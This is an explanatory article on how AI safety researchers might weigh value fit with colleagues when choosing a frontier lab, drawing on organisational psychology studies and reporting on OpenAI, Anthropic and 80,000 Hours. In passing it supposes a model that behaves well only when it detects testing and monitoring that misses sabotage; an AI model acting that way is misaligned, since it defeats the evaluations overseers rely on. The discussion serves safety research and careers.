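# Choosing an AI lab as a safety researcher: how far your values match those of the staff

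## Safety researchers, AI labs and the choice of an employer

Safety researchers work to understand or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Many of them work for labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This is unusual because a fair number of them believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and their employers are trying to build it. A researcher weighing an offer from a lab therefore has more to consider than salary and job title, including value fit, which is how closely the researcher's view of what is important matches that of the lab's staff.

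### The work and who pays for it

Alignment researchers try to make a model reliably do what its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes with to find out how it reaches its answers. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks. Labs also employ policy staff who write the rules for training and releasing a model, security engineers who protect the model's files from theft, and governance researchers who study what companies and governments should do.

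Much of this work is also done outside the labs. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review by a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good with their work, lists the main alternatives. METR and Apollo Research are nonprofits that test models for dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do research and policy work inside government, though they cannot match what labs pay. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI study policy, and Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and other universities have research groups. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research do technical work. Redwood pioneered AI control, a set of methods for keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, and labs later adopted it.

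These organisations are short of both scientists and other staff. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. He added that many organisations named operations as their biggest bottleneck.

### What people worried about AI disagree about

The people in all these places share a concern about catastrophe, but they differ widely over how likely it is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. The audience at the public event, a talk on the subject at Harvard,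 gave a median of around 50% in answer to a similar question. Those people had chosen to attend, and the wording and year of the two surveys differed, so the gap is better evidence of who worries about the risk than of how large the risk is.

Estimates from named individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) through 10–25% (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive) and 46% (the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) to above 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk). These people do not all mean the same event, and nobody can check the figures, but a person's estimate affects what they are willing to give up. If a year's delay would remove a tenth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 50% would expect the delay to raise humanity's chance of survival by five percentage points. Someone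 who puts it at 5% would expect a gain of half a point, and the benefits lost during that year would start to look large.

A separate dispute is over whether a careful lab should race to build very powerful AI. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff hold some version of the view that Fortune (2026) summarised in its report on a resignation there: no rival will act as responsibly, so the careful lab has the best chance of working out how to build such AI safely, and should get there first. The argument assumes that someone will build the technology anyway, that labs differ in how careful they are, and that a lab at the front can do things that a lab at the back cannot. There is some evidence for the last assumption. 80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of commitments tying safety measures to a model's capabilities, with influencing OpenAI and Google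 DeepMind to write similar ones. But every lab can make the same argument about its rivals, and each additional contender gives the others a reason to hurry. Commercial pressure also makes the labs behave more alike, which reduces the difference in care that the argument relies on.

Other people think AI development should stop, at least for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for doing this by treaty. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. Some who want development to stop think it is wrong to do any work that speeds up AI while no one has a plan for making it safe, which rules out most jobs at any lab. A common objection to stopping is that it could create a "hardware overhang". If research pauses while chips keep improving, progress may be sudden once research resumes, leaving less time to study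 models that resemble the dangerous ones.

In July 2026, 1,171 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its title why they wanted outside help. In a prisoner's dilemma, two labs would both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing whether or not its rival slows, so both race.

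*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that on September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to slow their rollout of more powerful systems. Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their endorsements leave open how much slower, who has to join, and what a lab does if a rival declines. Even people sympathetic to a slowdown disagree about what to expect. Todd told Qureshi that companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily, whereas The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that Pachocki expected them to slow down of their own accord.

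### What a lab offers and what it costs

A safety researcher at a lab may have access to stronger models than the public can use, far more computing power, better experimental tools and more capable collaborators. Someone designing a safety procedure can talk to the people who will have to follow it. These advantages are large for research that depends on the newest models and smaller for theoretical work. A lab job also teaches people how AI is developed in practice and gives them more career options later. 80,000 Hours thinks these benefits can matter more than direct impact early in a career.

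Some staff also get a say in decisions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who have clashed with executives and shifted company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and the company shifted to supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the researchers. Employees claim some of the credit, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources also point to a political backlash that executives had to answer anyway. These researchers are also very scarce, with pay packages that have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, so a new hire is unlikely to have the same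 leverage.

Confidentiality is the most immediate drawback of working at a lab. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi sees as a sign of the limits on dissent there. Some secrecy is necessary because a stolen model could do great harm, but the same rules can keep researchers from telling outsiders about their concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even acknowledging that they had signed.

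Researchers can also become dependent on a lab gradually. Labs pay much of their compensation in equity, meaning shares or options whose value depends on the company's success, which they release over several years. Some people stay longer than they think they should because of it. Later employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may also be wary of someone with a stake in a lab. The job itself can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead.

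The most serious drawback of working at a lab is contributing to what it does. Most jobs at a lab help it build more powerful systems sooner, and safety work can too. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. Alignment researchers developed it to make models controllable, but it also made them far more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

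80,000 Hours finds weak the argument that none of this matters because someone else would take the job. The argument is about counterfactual impact, which is what changes because this person took the job, compared with what would have happened otherwise. An offer is some evidence that the lab expects the candidate to do the work better than the runner-up, and if the work is harmful, doing it better is worse. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, in which case one more acceptance means more work gets done. In a safety post, by contrast, a better researcher is a gain, though a smaller one when there are many good applicants.

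### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

Since 2023, 80,000 Hours has given the same overall verdict on working at an AI company, "it's complicated", and says the answer depends on the role, the company and the person. It favours roles aimed directly at catastrophic risk, including information security, which it guesses is worth doing even at a careless company. It tells readers to judge a company by costly actions, such as large expenditures and corporate deals, and to discount what its staff say. It looks for people who understand the risks well, are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure, and could afford to leave.

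The tone behind 80,000 Hours's verdict has become more negative. In June 2023, it described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety" and declined to choose among them. It listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance and security as one of three main advantages of working at one, and thought many roles advancing AI capabilities, especially junior ones, would do no harm.

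The August 2024 revision followed a bad year at OpenAI. The board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024 several senior people resigned from the team working on the control of superintelligent AI, citing a lack of support. The company had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised. The revised review cites these events as reasons for doubt. It no longer lists influence over the lab as an advantage, and it warns that wanting to change a lab's culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. Its list of drawbacks now includes financial and social incentives that make it harder to think objectively about risk. The earlier version warned against roles that mainly help the company succeed, such as certain technical work, marketing and fundraising. The revision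 extends this warning to nearly all roles outside safety, including HR and operations, unless the candidate has great trust in the leadership.

One reason for caution about this advice is that its facts about particular companies date largely from 2024. For instance, it marks Meta down for having expressed no concern about catastrophic risk, but Meta's present chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July 2026 statement and wrote of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Another reason, which the review discloses, is that a cofounder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

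80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a newer page for people already at labs, tells them that they hold "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It cites OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. This is in slight tension with the advice not to join for the sake of influence. The two are compatible if influence is worth using once someone has it but unwise to count on beforehand, which seems to be roughly 80,000 Hours' view.

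### Why colleagues' views are a question of their own

A candidate could consider the pay, the role and the lab's overall effect on the world and still know little about their future colleagues' views. Those views can vary even when these factors don't, and they may differ from the views of the lab's leaders. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI employees' political donations departed from their leaders' politics and aligned with those of the company's main competitor.

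Colleagues also affect whether and how a lab acts on a researcher's findings. They review the work, allocate computing power and decide whether a worrying result justifies a delay. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a single vice-president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*), so colleagues there now include more people from outside safety. Over time, colleagues may change what the researcher believes, for good reasons or bad. Staff acting together can also change a company's direction, as OpenAI's staff did in restoring Altman.

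Asking staff how dangerous they think AI is isn't enough either, because people who agree about the danger can make different choices about staying at a lab. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Fortune reported that two current employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. He agreed with Coxon that AI might kill people on a vast scale, but he stayed at the company.

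## What it means for a researcher's values to match a lab's

Coxon and Hubinger may have differed in their values, in their views about which plan would work, or in how much they trusted Anthropic's leaders. The distinction matters because evidence can settle only some of these differences.

Value fit is a match between what a researcher and the lab's staff think is important. Organisational psychologists usually call this "value congruence", and they use "value" more narrowly than most people do. *Complementary and Supplementary Fit* (Cable and Edwards, 2004) follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz in defining a value as a belief about desirable ends or conduct that holds across situations, guides choices, and ranks above or below other values. The ranking matters most at a lab, because nearly everyone who builds frontier AI would say that caution is good, but they differ over what they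 would give up for it, such as a month's lead over a rival.

Valuing something is also different from wanting a particular amount of it. Two researchers may both think testing is very important, while one wants six weeks of it before a release and the other, who trusts automated tests more, wants two. Cable and Edwards surveyed 963 employees of four water agencies to see how sharing an employer's values relates to getting as much as one wants of things like autonomy and pay. The data favoured an account on which each has its own effect. There was less support for two rival accounts: that shared values matter only because they make people more likely to get what they want from a job, and that only shared values matter, with getting what one wants merely accompanying them. A researcher could therefore share a lab's values and still get too little of what they want from the job.

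### Facts, strategy, liking and trust

A disagreement about facts would end if both sides came to make the same predictions. Suppose two researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and think a three-month delay would cut it to 9%. One would accept the delay, but the other would not, because she gives more weight to the medicines AI might produce in those months. They agree on every prediction, so their values must differ. If one had put the chance at 1% and the other at 30%, they might still disagree often, even if they weighed lives and medicines identically.

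Disputes about strategy involve both predictions and values. For example, whether a careful lab should race depends partly on whether rivals would slow down if the lab slowed down, and partly on whether it is ever acceptable to build something so dangerous. One test is to ask each side whether it would still disagree if the other side's predictions were right. The test is imperfect because people find convenient predictions easier to believe, so a difference in values can look like a disagreement about evidence.

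Liking one's colleagues and trusting the leadership often accompany value fit. *The value of value congruence* (Edwards and Cable, 2009) modelled liking and trust, along with better communication and more predictable colleagues, as steps by which shared values lead to satisfaction and a wish to stay. This model requires liking and trust to be distinct from shared values. They can also have other sources. A researcher can enjoy the company of people whose priorities alarm her, or trust a chief executive to carry out plans she disagrees with.

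A person can also understand a culture without sharing it. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* (Lu, Chatman and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys and emails at a midsized technology firm. Sharing the firm's values was related to whether people chose to leave, while understanding its values and norms correctly was related to how closely their language followed their colleagues'. So a new hire who soon sounds like everyone else may understand the firm's values without holding them.

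### Fit by resemblance and fit by difference

A person can suit an organisation by resembling the people there or by having something they lack. The psychologists Muchinsky and Monahan named these supplementary and complementary fit in 1987. Supplementary fit exists when someone "possesses characteristics which are similar to other individuals" in the environment (quoted in Edwards, 2008, *Person-Environment Fit in Organizations*). Complementary fit exists when one side's strength makes up for the other's weakness or need. For example, a lab may need a skill that the researcher has, or the researcher may need computing power that the lab has. Edwards reviewed nearly a century of theories about fit and found many of them too vague about what fit was.

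Value fit is supplementary, meaning that the researcher resembles the staff, but a lab often hires a safety researcher for complementary reasons, to supply a skill it lacks. It may have hundreds of people who can train a model and only a few who can find out whether the model is deceiving them. A researcher can fit in both ways. Vleugels (2024), in *Person-environment fit*, reports that psychologists call this combination "optimum fit", but that nobody has established which mixture of resemblance and difference works best.

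A researcher can have one kind of fit without the other when the thing a lab lacks is a value. If nearly all its engineers rank speed above caution, the lab may need someone who ranks caution above speed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from industrial disasters and suggests that organisations should accept and reward "curmudgeons", meaning people who are critical to a pathological degree. A curmudgeon does not resemble her colleagues, but she may still have complementary fit if the lab wants her criticism. If it hired her mainly to reassure regulators, her caution meets no need that her colleagues recognise, and she has neither kind of fit. Whether being different makes a researcher more effective is a separate question from whether she fits.

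### Job, team, supervisor and organisation

A researcher can also fit one part of a workplace and not another. An interpretability researcher might love the problem she works on and share her team's priorities, but report to a manager who cares only about publications and think the company should not be training its next model. Her answer to whether she fits the lab would depend on which of these she had in mind.

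Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005), in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, pooled 172 studies of these kinds of fit. The correlation between fit with the organisation and fit with the job was 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Fit with the organisation correlated less strongly with fit with the team (0.54) and fit with the supervisor (0.46), and the correlation between team fit and supervisor fit was only 0.37. People who fit in one way tend to fit in others, but there are many exceptions.

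Even the high figure for job and organisation depends heavily on how psychologists collected the data. It was 0.74 when they asked people directly how well they fitted, but 0.24 when they compared descriptions of the person and the workplace from different sources, possibly because people who are happy at work give high ratings to everything. The figure for team and organisation was instead lower when they asked directly (0.48) than when they compared descriptions (0.60). Several of these estimates rest on only three to five studies.

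Values can match at one level of an organization and not at another. Ostroff, Shin and Kinicki (2005), in *Multiple perspectives of congruence*, studied 951 employees of 113 bank branches and examined their match with the workgroup and with the manager separately. They found that how much a match mattered depended on the kind of match and on the value.

### Measuring fit

*Person-organization fit theory and research* (Kristof-Brown, Schneider and Su, 2023) lists how best to measure fit as one of six "conundrums". The simplest way is to ask people whether they fit. *Employee Fit* (2022), a research summary from QIC-WD, an American centre that studies the child welfare workforce, gives a typical survey item: "My personal values match my organization's values and culture." Answers to this measure perceived fit. To measure actual fit, psychologists collect separate descriptions of the person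 and the workplace and compare them. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson call the result subjective fit if the same person gave both descriptions, and objective fit if they came from different sources. For an objective measure at a lab, one could ask a researcher how important caution is to her and ask her colleagues how important it is to them.

Perceived and actual fit are often only weakly related. Kristof-Brown and colleagues suggest that people interpret their surroundings in ways that protect their self-image, and that they would find it uncomfortable to report both a poor fit and high satisfaction. Fit with an organisation correlated at 0.77 with commitment to it when people judged their own fit, 0.44 when psychologists compared the same person's descriptions of themselves and the organisation, and 0.27 when those descriptions came from different sources. A researcher who feels at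 home in a lab has therefore learned less about her colleagues' priorities than she might think.

The usual way to compare descriptions is a difference score, which subtracts one rating from the other and ignores the sign. Suppose people rate the importance of caution from 1 to 7, and a lab's rating is 4. A researcher at 6 and a researcher at 2 both get a score of 2 and appear to fit equally badly. But the researcher at 6 thinks the lab releases models before anyone understands them, and the researcher at 2 thinks it wastes weeks on pointless tests, so any change in the lab's caution that pleased one would annoy the other.

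Keeping the sign would distinguish these two, but it would still lose the level. A researcher at 7 in a lab at 6 has the same signed gap as a researcher at 2 in a lab at 1, even though the first lab might delay a release over one worrying test result and the second might never have run the test.

Edwards (2007), in *Polynomial Regression and Response Surface Methodology*, explains a method that keeps the two ratings separate. Let X be the rating of the workplace, Y the rating of the person and Z an outcome such as job satisfaction. From data on many people, the method estimates the numbers b₀ to b₅ in this equation:

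Z = b₀ + b₁X + b₂Y + b₃X² + b₄XY + b₅Y²

A squared difference score is a special case of the polynomial regression equation. The expression b(X − Y)² multiplies out to bX² − 2bXY + bY², so using such a score assumes that the coefficients on X and Y (b₁ and b₂) are zero, that those on X² and Y² (b₃ and b₅) are equal, and that the one on XY (b₄) is −2 times b₃. Under these assumptions, only the size of the gap between the two ratings matters, not its direction or how high or low the ratings are. Polynomial regression tests these assumptions, and they usually fail.

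Edwards gives an example with 358 job seekers, who rated how much variety a job offered, how much they wanted, and how satisfied they were with the job. With 0 as the middle of each scale, the estimated equation was:

Z = 5.628 + 0.314X − 0.118Y − 0.145X² + 0.299XY − 0.102Y²

The equation predicts satisfaction of 5.51 for someone whose job offered one point above the middle of the scale and who wanted one point below it, and 4.65 for someone in the reverse position. The gap is two points in both cases, so a difference score would have given them the same score. The equation accounted for only about 16% of the variation in satisfaction, so many other things also mattered to these people.

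Kristof-Brown and colleagues found the same asymmetry in many of the studies that used this method. Getting less of something than people wanted generally harmed their attitudes more than getting too much of it. If caution works the same way, the researcher at 6 would be worse off in a lab at 4 than the researcher at 2 would be. That is a guess, since these studies were about ordinary workplaces and mostly about other values.

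### What both sides want to avoid

Most research on value fit measures what people strive for. Schuh, van Quaquebeke and colleagues (2016), in *Does it take more than ideals?*, call these ideal values and add counter-ideal values, which people seek to avoid. You cannot infer one from the other, because someone who does not strive for power may be indifferent to it or determined to avoid it. Some companies publish counter-ideals. The technology company Heraeus, for example, says it will not contribute to developing weapons. At an AI lab, a questionnaire about ideals would not distinguish between two people who both strive for safe and useful AI if only one of them wants to avoid building superintelligence.

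Schuh and colleagues recruited employees through a German online panel. Each person rated how important it was to them to strive for, and to avoid, each of 20 values, including ambition, tradition, altruism and variety. They also answered the same two questions about their organisation. Three weeks later, they answered seven questions about how much they trusted the organisation. The 672 people who gave complete answers worked in nearly 20 sectors, most commonly healthcare and manufacturing.

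Ideals and counter-ideals were far from exact opposites. Their average correlation was −0.22 for people's own values and −0.33 for their organisations', where exact opposites would have given −1. Difference scores were then calculated for four areas of values. In all four, people whose ideals were further from their organisation's trusted it less. In every area except conservation, which covers tradition and conformity, gaps in counter-ideals also went with lower trust, even after allowing for gaps in ideals. The association was generally weaker for counter-ideals than for ideals.

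Because critics say that polynomial regression often lacks the statistical power to detect the patterns it looks for, Schuh and colleagues used it alongside difference scores. The regression confirmed that counter-ideals helped to predict trust, but the evidence that the match itself was responsible was less consistent. For ideals, only two areas showed a clear fall in trust as employees and organisations diverged, namely conservation and self-enhancement (ambition and success). For counter-ideals, the areas were self-enhancement and openness to change. Employees placed more trust in organisations that strove for altruism and equality, whatever the employees' own values were. Caution might work the same way. A very cautious lab might win the trust even of people who care little about caution, in which case fit would explain less than how cautious the lab is.

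Trust was also higher when both sides felt strongly about a value, rating it very high or very low, than when both rated it in the middle.

Only about 11% of the people invited to the study took part in the first stage. The employees described their organisations' values themselves, so the results concern subjective fit. The study measured trust only once, at the end, so people who already distrusted their employer may have described its values as unlike their own because of that distrust.

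### Three hard cases

Three invented researchers show where the definition of value fit needs care.

Suppose Ines, a safety researcher, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, as do most of her colleagues. They think a careful lab should race to build very powerful AI before a careless one does, and she disagrees. Whether her values differ from theirs depends on her reason. If she thinks rivals would slow down if her lab did, she disagrees with her colleagues about a fact, and the rivals' behaviour might one day settle it. But if she accepts that racing offers the best odds of survival and still thinks it wrong to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it, she holds a value her colleagues don't, and no forecast will change that. Many people have both objections and would have trouble saying how much each contributes to their view.

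Tomas joins a safety team that rates the importance of caution at 6, as he does. The lab's leaders rate it at 3. His gap is 0 with his team and 3 with the leaders, an average of 1.5. A colleague who rates caution at 4.5 is 1.5 away from both groups, so she has the same average. But she disagrees mildly with everyone, while Tomas meets disagreement only when the leaders have to approve something his team wants. It is therefore better to state value fit separately for each group than as one figure. Which group matters most depends on the decision. Teammates may decide whether his experiment is worth running, and executives whether its result delays a release. His fit with the team may also not last, since a reorganisation like OpenAI's merger of safety and research could suddenly give him new colleagues.

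Ruth agrees with all of her lab's published principles. After she joins, she finds that people skip tests when a deadline is close and that nobody thinks this odd. Under the definition, a match depends on what the lab's people think important, so Ruth's values don't match the lab's if their choices reflect their priorities. She has encountered the lab's dominant culture, the beliefs, priorities and habits that most staff and leaders take for granted. The published principles are only weak evidence about that culture, because they are easy to write down.

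Kroll and colleagues write that such a gap can open when people come to carry out risk management for its own sake, completing reviews and documents without reducing the risk. They also write that business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem of the 737 MAX-8 that later contributed to fatal crashes. They reject the worry about AI-caused extinction that brings many safety researchers to labs, but their account of organisations does not depend on that view.

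The gap need not mean that anyone is insincere. Kroll and colleagues also describe a model that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about bias, but they used past spending to represent medical need. Less was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Ruth's colleagues could likewise care about caution as much as she does but work under deadlines that prevent it. She would then share their values but not their habits. An outsider would see the same behavior if her colleagues cared less about caution, but the remedy would be different. Colleagues who share her values might welcome a later deadline, while those who don't would have little use for it.

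### Why a lab's culture is hard to read

The example of a lab "at 4" on caution assumed that a lab has a single position. An average of 4 could mean that everyone is at 4, or that half the staff are at 1 and the other half at 7. In the divided lab, a researcher at 4 matches the average but is three points away from everyone on the staff. Leaders can also differ from staff, as the political donations at OpenAI suggest.

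Knowledge can be spread through an organisation as unevenly as values. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail. An outsider asking about the seals would have formed a different view of NASA's caution depending on whom she asked.

To compare a person with an organisation's culture, psychologists have either averaged the staff's own characteristics or asked staff to describe the organisation. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that fit correlated with job satisfaction at 0.30 in studies that used averages and at 0.22 in studies that used descriptions, a slight difference based on only 19 studies. They had expected descriptions to predict attitudes better, because an organisation's whole history shapes its culture, while an average reflects only current members. A researcher trying to learn a lab's culture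 therefore cannot assume that asking staff about the lab is better than asking them about themselves.

Cultures and the people in them change, and Vleugels thinks most research on fit is mistaken to treat them as fixed. He describes several ways in which people restore a fit they have lost. They may change the workplace, themselves, or only how they see things, for instance by deciding that a feature of the job they disliked was never very important. If a researcher is two points away from her lab when she joins and matches it a year later, she cannot tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

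## Whether shared values make a safety researcher more effective

A safety researcher is effective if AI does less harm because of her work. Sharing her colleagues' values might help, because people listen to colleagues who share their goals. It might also make her less effective, because a lab whose staff share her concerns may already have someone doing what she would do.

### The argument that fit helps

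The case for fit rests on three premises:

1. Safety research mostly reduces risk when other people at the lab act on it.
2. People tell more to colleagues who share their aims, trust them more, and are readier to use their work.
3. The work that colleagues take up is work that reduces risk.

If all three are true, a researcher who shares the lab's values will reduce risk more than an equally able one who doesn't.

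Suppose a researcher suspects that a new model behaves well only when it can detect that it is being tested. To find out, she needs engineers to explain how they trained it and a manager to give her enough computing power to repeat the test at scale. If she is right, she also needs executives to delay the release. Any of these people can obstruct her without refusing outright. An engineer can answer slowly, and the manager can offer her the computing power next quarter, when the model is already on sale.

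A researcher's colleagues matter less when the lab publishes her work, since other labs can use it even if her own doesn't. Adoption also doesn't guarantee that the work is good. If she and her colleagues all overrate the same kind of monitoring, they will install her monitor quickly, and it will miss whatever none of them thought of.

### What studies of job performance found

Psychologists have tested a general version of this argument in ordinary jobs. In *The use of person-organization fit in employment decision making*, Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006) examined whether employers could justify hiring people for their fit with the organisation. They pooled 36 samples, totalling 5,377 people, and estimated a correlation of 0.15 between fit and job performance.

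That correlation is weak. Its square, which is the share of the variation in performance that goes with variation in fit, is about 2%. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of people above the median in fit will also be above the median in performance, compared with 50% if fit had nothing to do with performance. Someone whose fit is better than that of 84% of colleagues would have an expected performance at about the 56th percentile.

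The 0.15 correlation is also an average over different workplaces. Arthur and colleagues estimated how much the true correlation varied between settings, and the lower end of their range included zero, so fit may do nothing for performance in some workplaces. Fit better predicted who would leave (0.24, from eight samples), and it predicted attitudes such as job satisfaction better still (0.31, from 109 samples). Of the three ranges, only the one for attitudes excluded zero. Attitudes also accounted for part of the link between fit and performance, which suggests that people who fit do somewhat better work partly because they like the job more. Trust may be one reason they like it more, as the next section discusses.

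*A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes* (Hoffman and Woehr, 2006) pooled studies of how fit relates to performance, turnover and "organizational citizenship" (helpful things people do outside their job), and described the relationships as weak to moderate. Their strength depended on how the original studies had measured fit. Because people's own sense of fitting in has little to do with measured similarity, this is a reason to be cautious about any single number.

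A correlation between shared values and performance can't show which came first, because someone whose work goes well may come to feel that she belongs. Studies of employees also leave out people who fitted so badly that they turned the job down or never got an offer, so these studies provide little evidence about extreme misfit.

For a candidate with two otherwise equal offers, these results are a mild reason to prefer the lab where she fits better. A better manager or twice as much computing power could easily matter more.

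### What a performance rating leaves out

Studies of this kind usually measure job performance by a supervisor's rating, which reflects how well someone does what the employer wants. That is a sensible measure for most jobs but less so for a safety researcher's, because part of her job may be to tell the employer that it wants the wrong thing.

One researcher might spend four months showing that the lab's monitoring misses a kind of sabotage, leading the lab to delay a release by six weeks to fix it while a rival gets to market first. Another might build a test that every model passes, with results that the product team puts in its launch material. The second researcher could easily get the better rating, though the first did far more to reduce risk. Supervisors may also rate people like themselves more highly. For both reasons, 0.15 could overstate how much fit helps a researcher prevent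 harm.

Performance ratings could also understate the effect of shared values. A rating covers a whole year of mostly routine work, but a safety researcher's value may depend on one week in which she has an unwelcome result and needs people to believe it. Trust could matter far more in that week than in the rest of the year. If her warning prevents an accident, there is no event for anyone to credit her with. Her supervisor also has little reason to count benefits outside the company, such as a method that three other labs copy.

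So the meta-analyses provide some evidence that fit helps people do what their employers ask. Whether it helps safety researchers reduce risk depends on what their employers ask for.

### Support for similar work in AI companies

More direct evidence comes from studies of people who do related work in industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI", a label that covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Most of these studies concern harms much smaller than human extinction, but the people in them, like safety researchers, have to persuade engineers to do extra work that doesn't obviously help the product.

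Early studies found that this work depended on individual advocates. Some developers discovered bias in their models by accident, and others started informal checks after casual conversations with colleagues. In one study, companies told staff to respond to public calamities, and ideally avoid them, instead of looking for harmful biases. From about 2023, researchers found more companies with specialised jobs and in-house testing procedures. Good documentation counted towards some employees' performance targets.

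Over the same period, more employees came to see responsible AI as important, but their daily work did not reliably change. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to a lack of organisational support. This is a problem for the second premise of the argument for fit, because colleagues can share a researcher's aims and still not use her work if nobody has given them the time. Conversely, if a release checklist requires her test, an engineer will run it whether or not he cares about the result, so she needs less agreement from him.

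But companies in finance, healthcare and other regulated fields often required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it. Most of this evidence comes from what employees told researchers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

The best-known case of a safety team whose company didn't support it is OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023, OpenAI announced the team, which was to work out how to control AI more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years.

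Less than a year later the team no longer existed. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and the team's share was far smaller than the pledge implied. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but the leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

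In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that the team got only 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) noted that the investigation drew on memos by people who later left to found their own AI companies. Some of the investigation's material therefore comes from Altman's competitors, but Kahn's sources had described a similar shortage two years earlier.

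Whether 1–2% broke the promise depends on how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over the four years, but one of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the first two readings, the team got far less than it was promised. On the third, OpenAI was roughly on schedule when it closed the team, and nobody could have shown before 2027 that it had broken its promise. A researcher who joined because of the pledge would have had no way to enforce it.

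The team's position also depended on Sutskever, who as a board member had voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return, and the team lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for compute. Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever formally left. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quoted Leike as saying that he had long disagreed with the leadership about "the company's core priorities". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by late August, including the cofounder John Schulman.

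OpenAI's leaders said the change reflected a different view of how to make AI safe. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work. They wanted more testing of the models the company was building and less theorising about future ones. The company said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this reasoning seriously, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The reasoning has some merit, because researchers who sit next to the people training a model may learn more and get their ideas adopted more easily, as the argument for fit would predict.

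Sutskever's public farewell was also much warmer than that of Leike, who led the team with him. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial".

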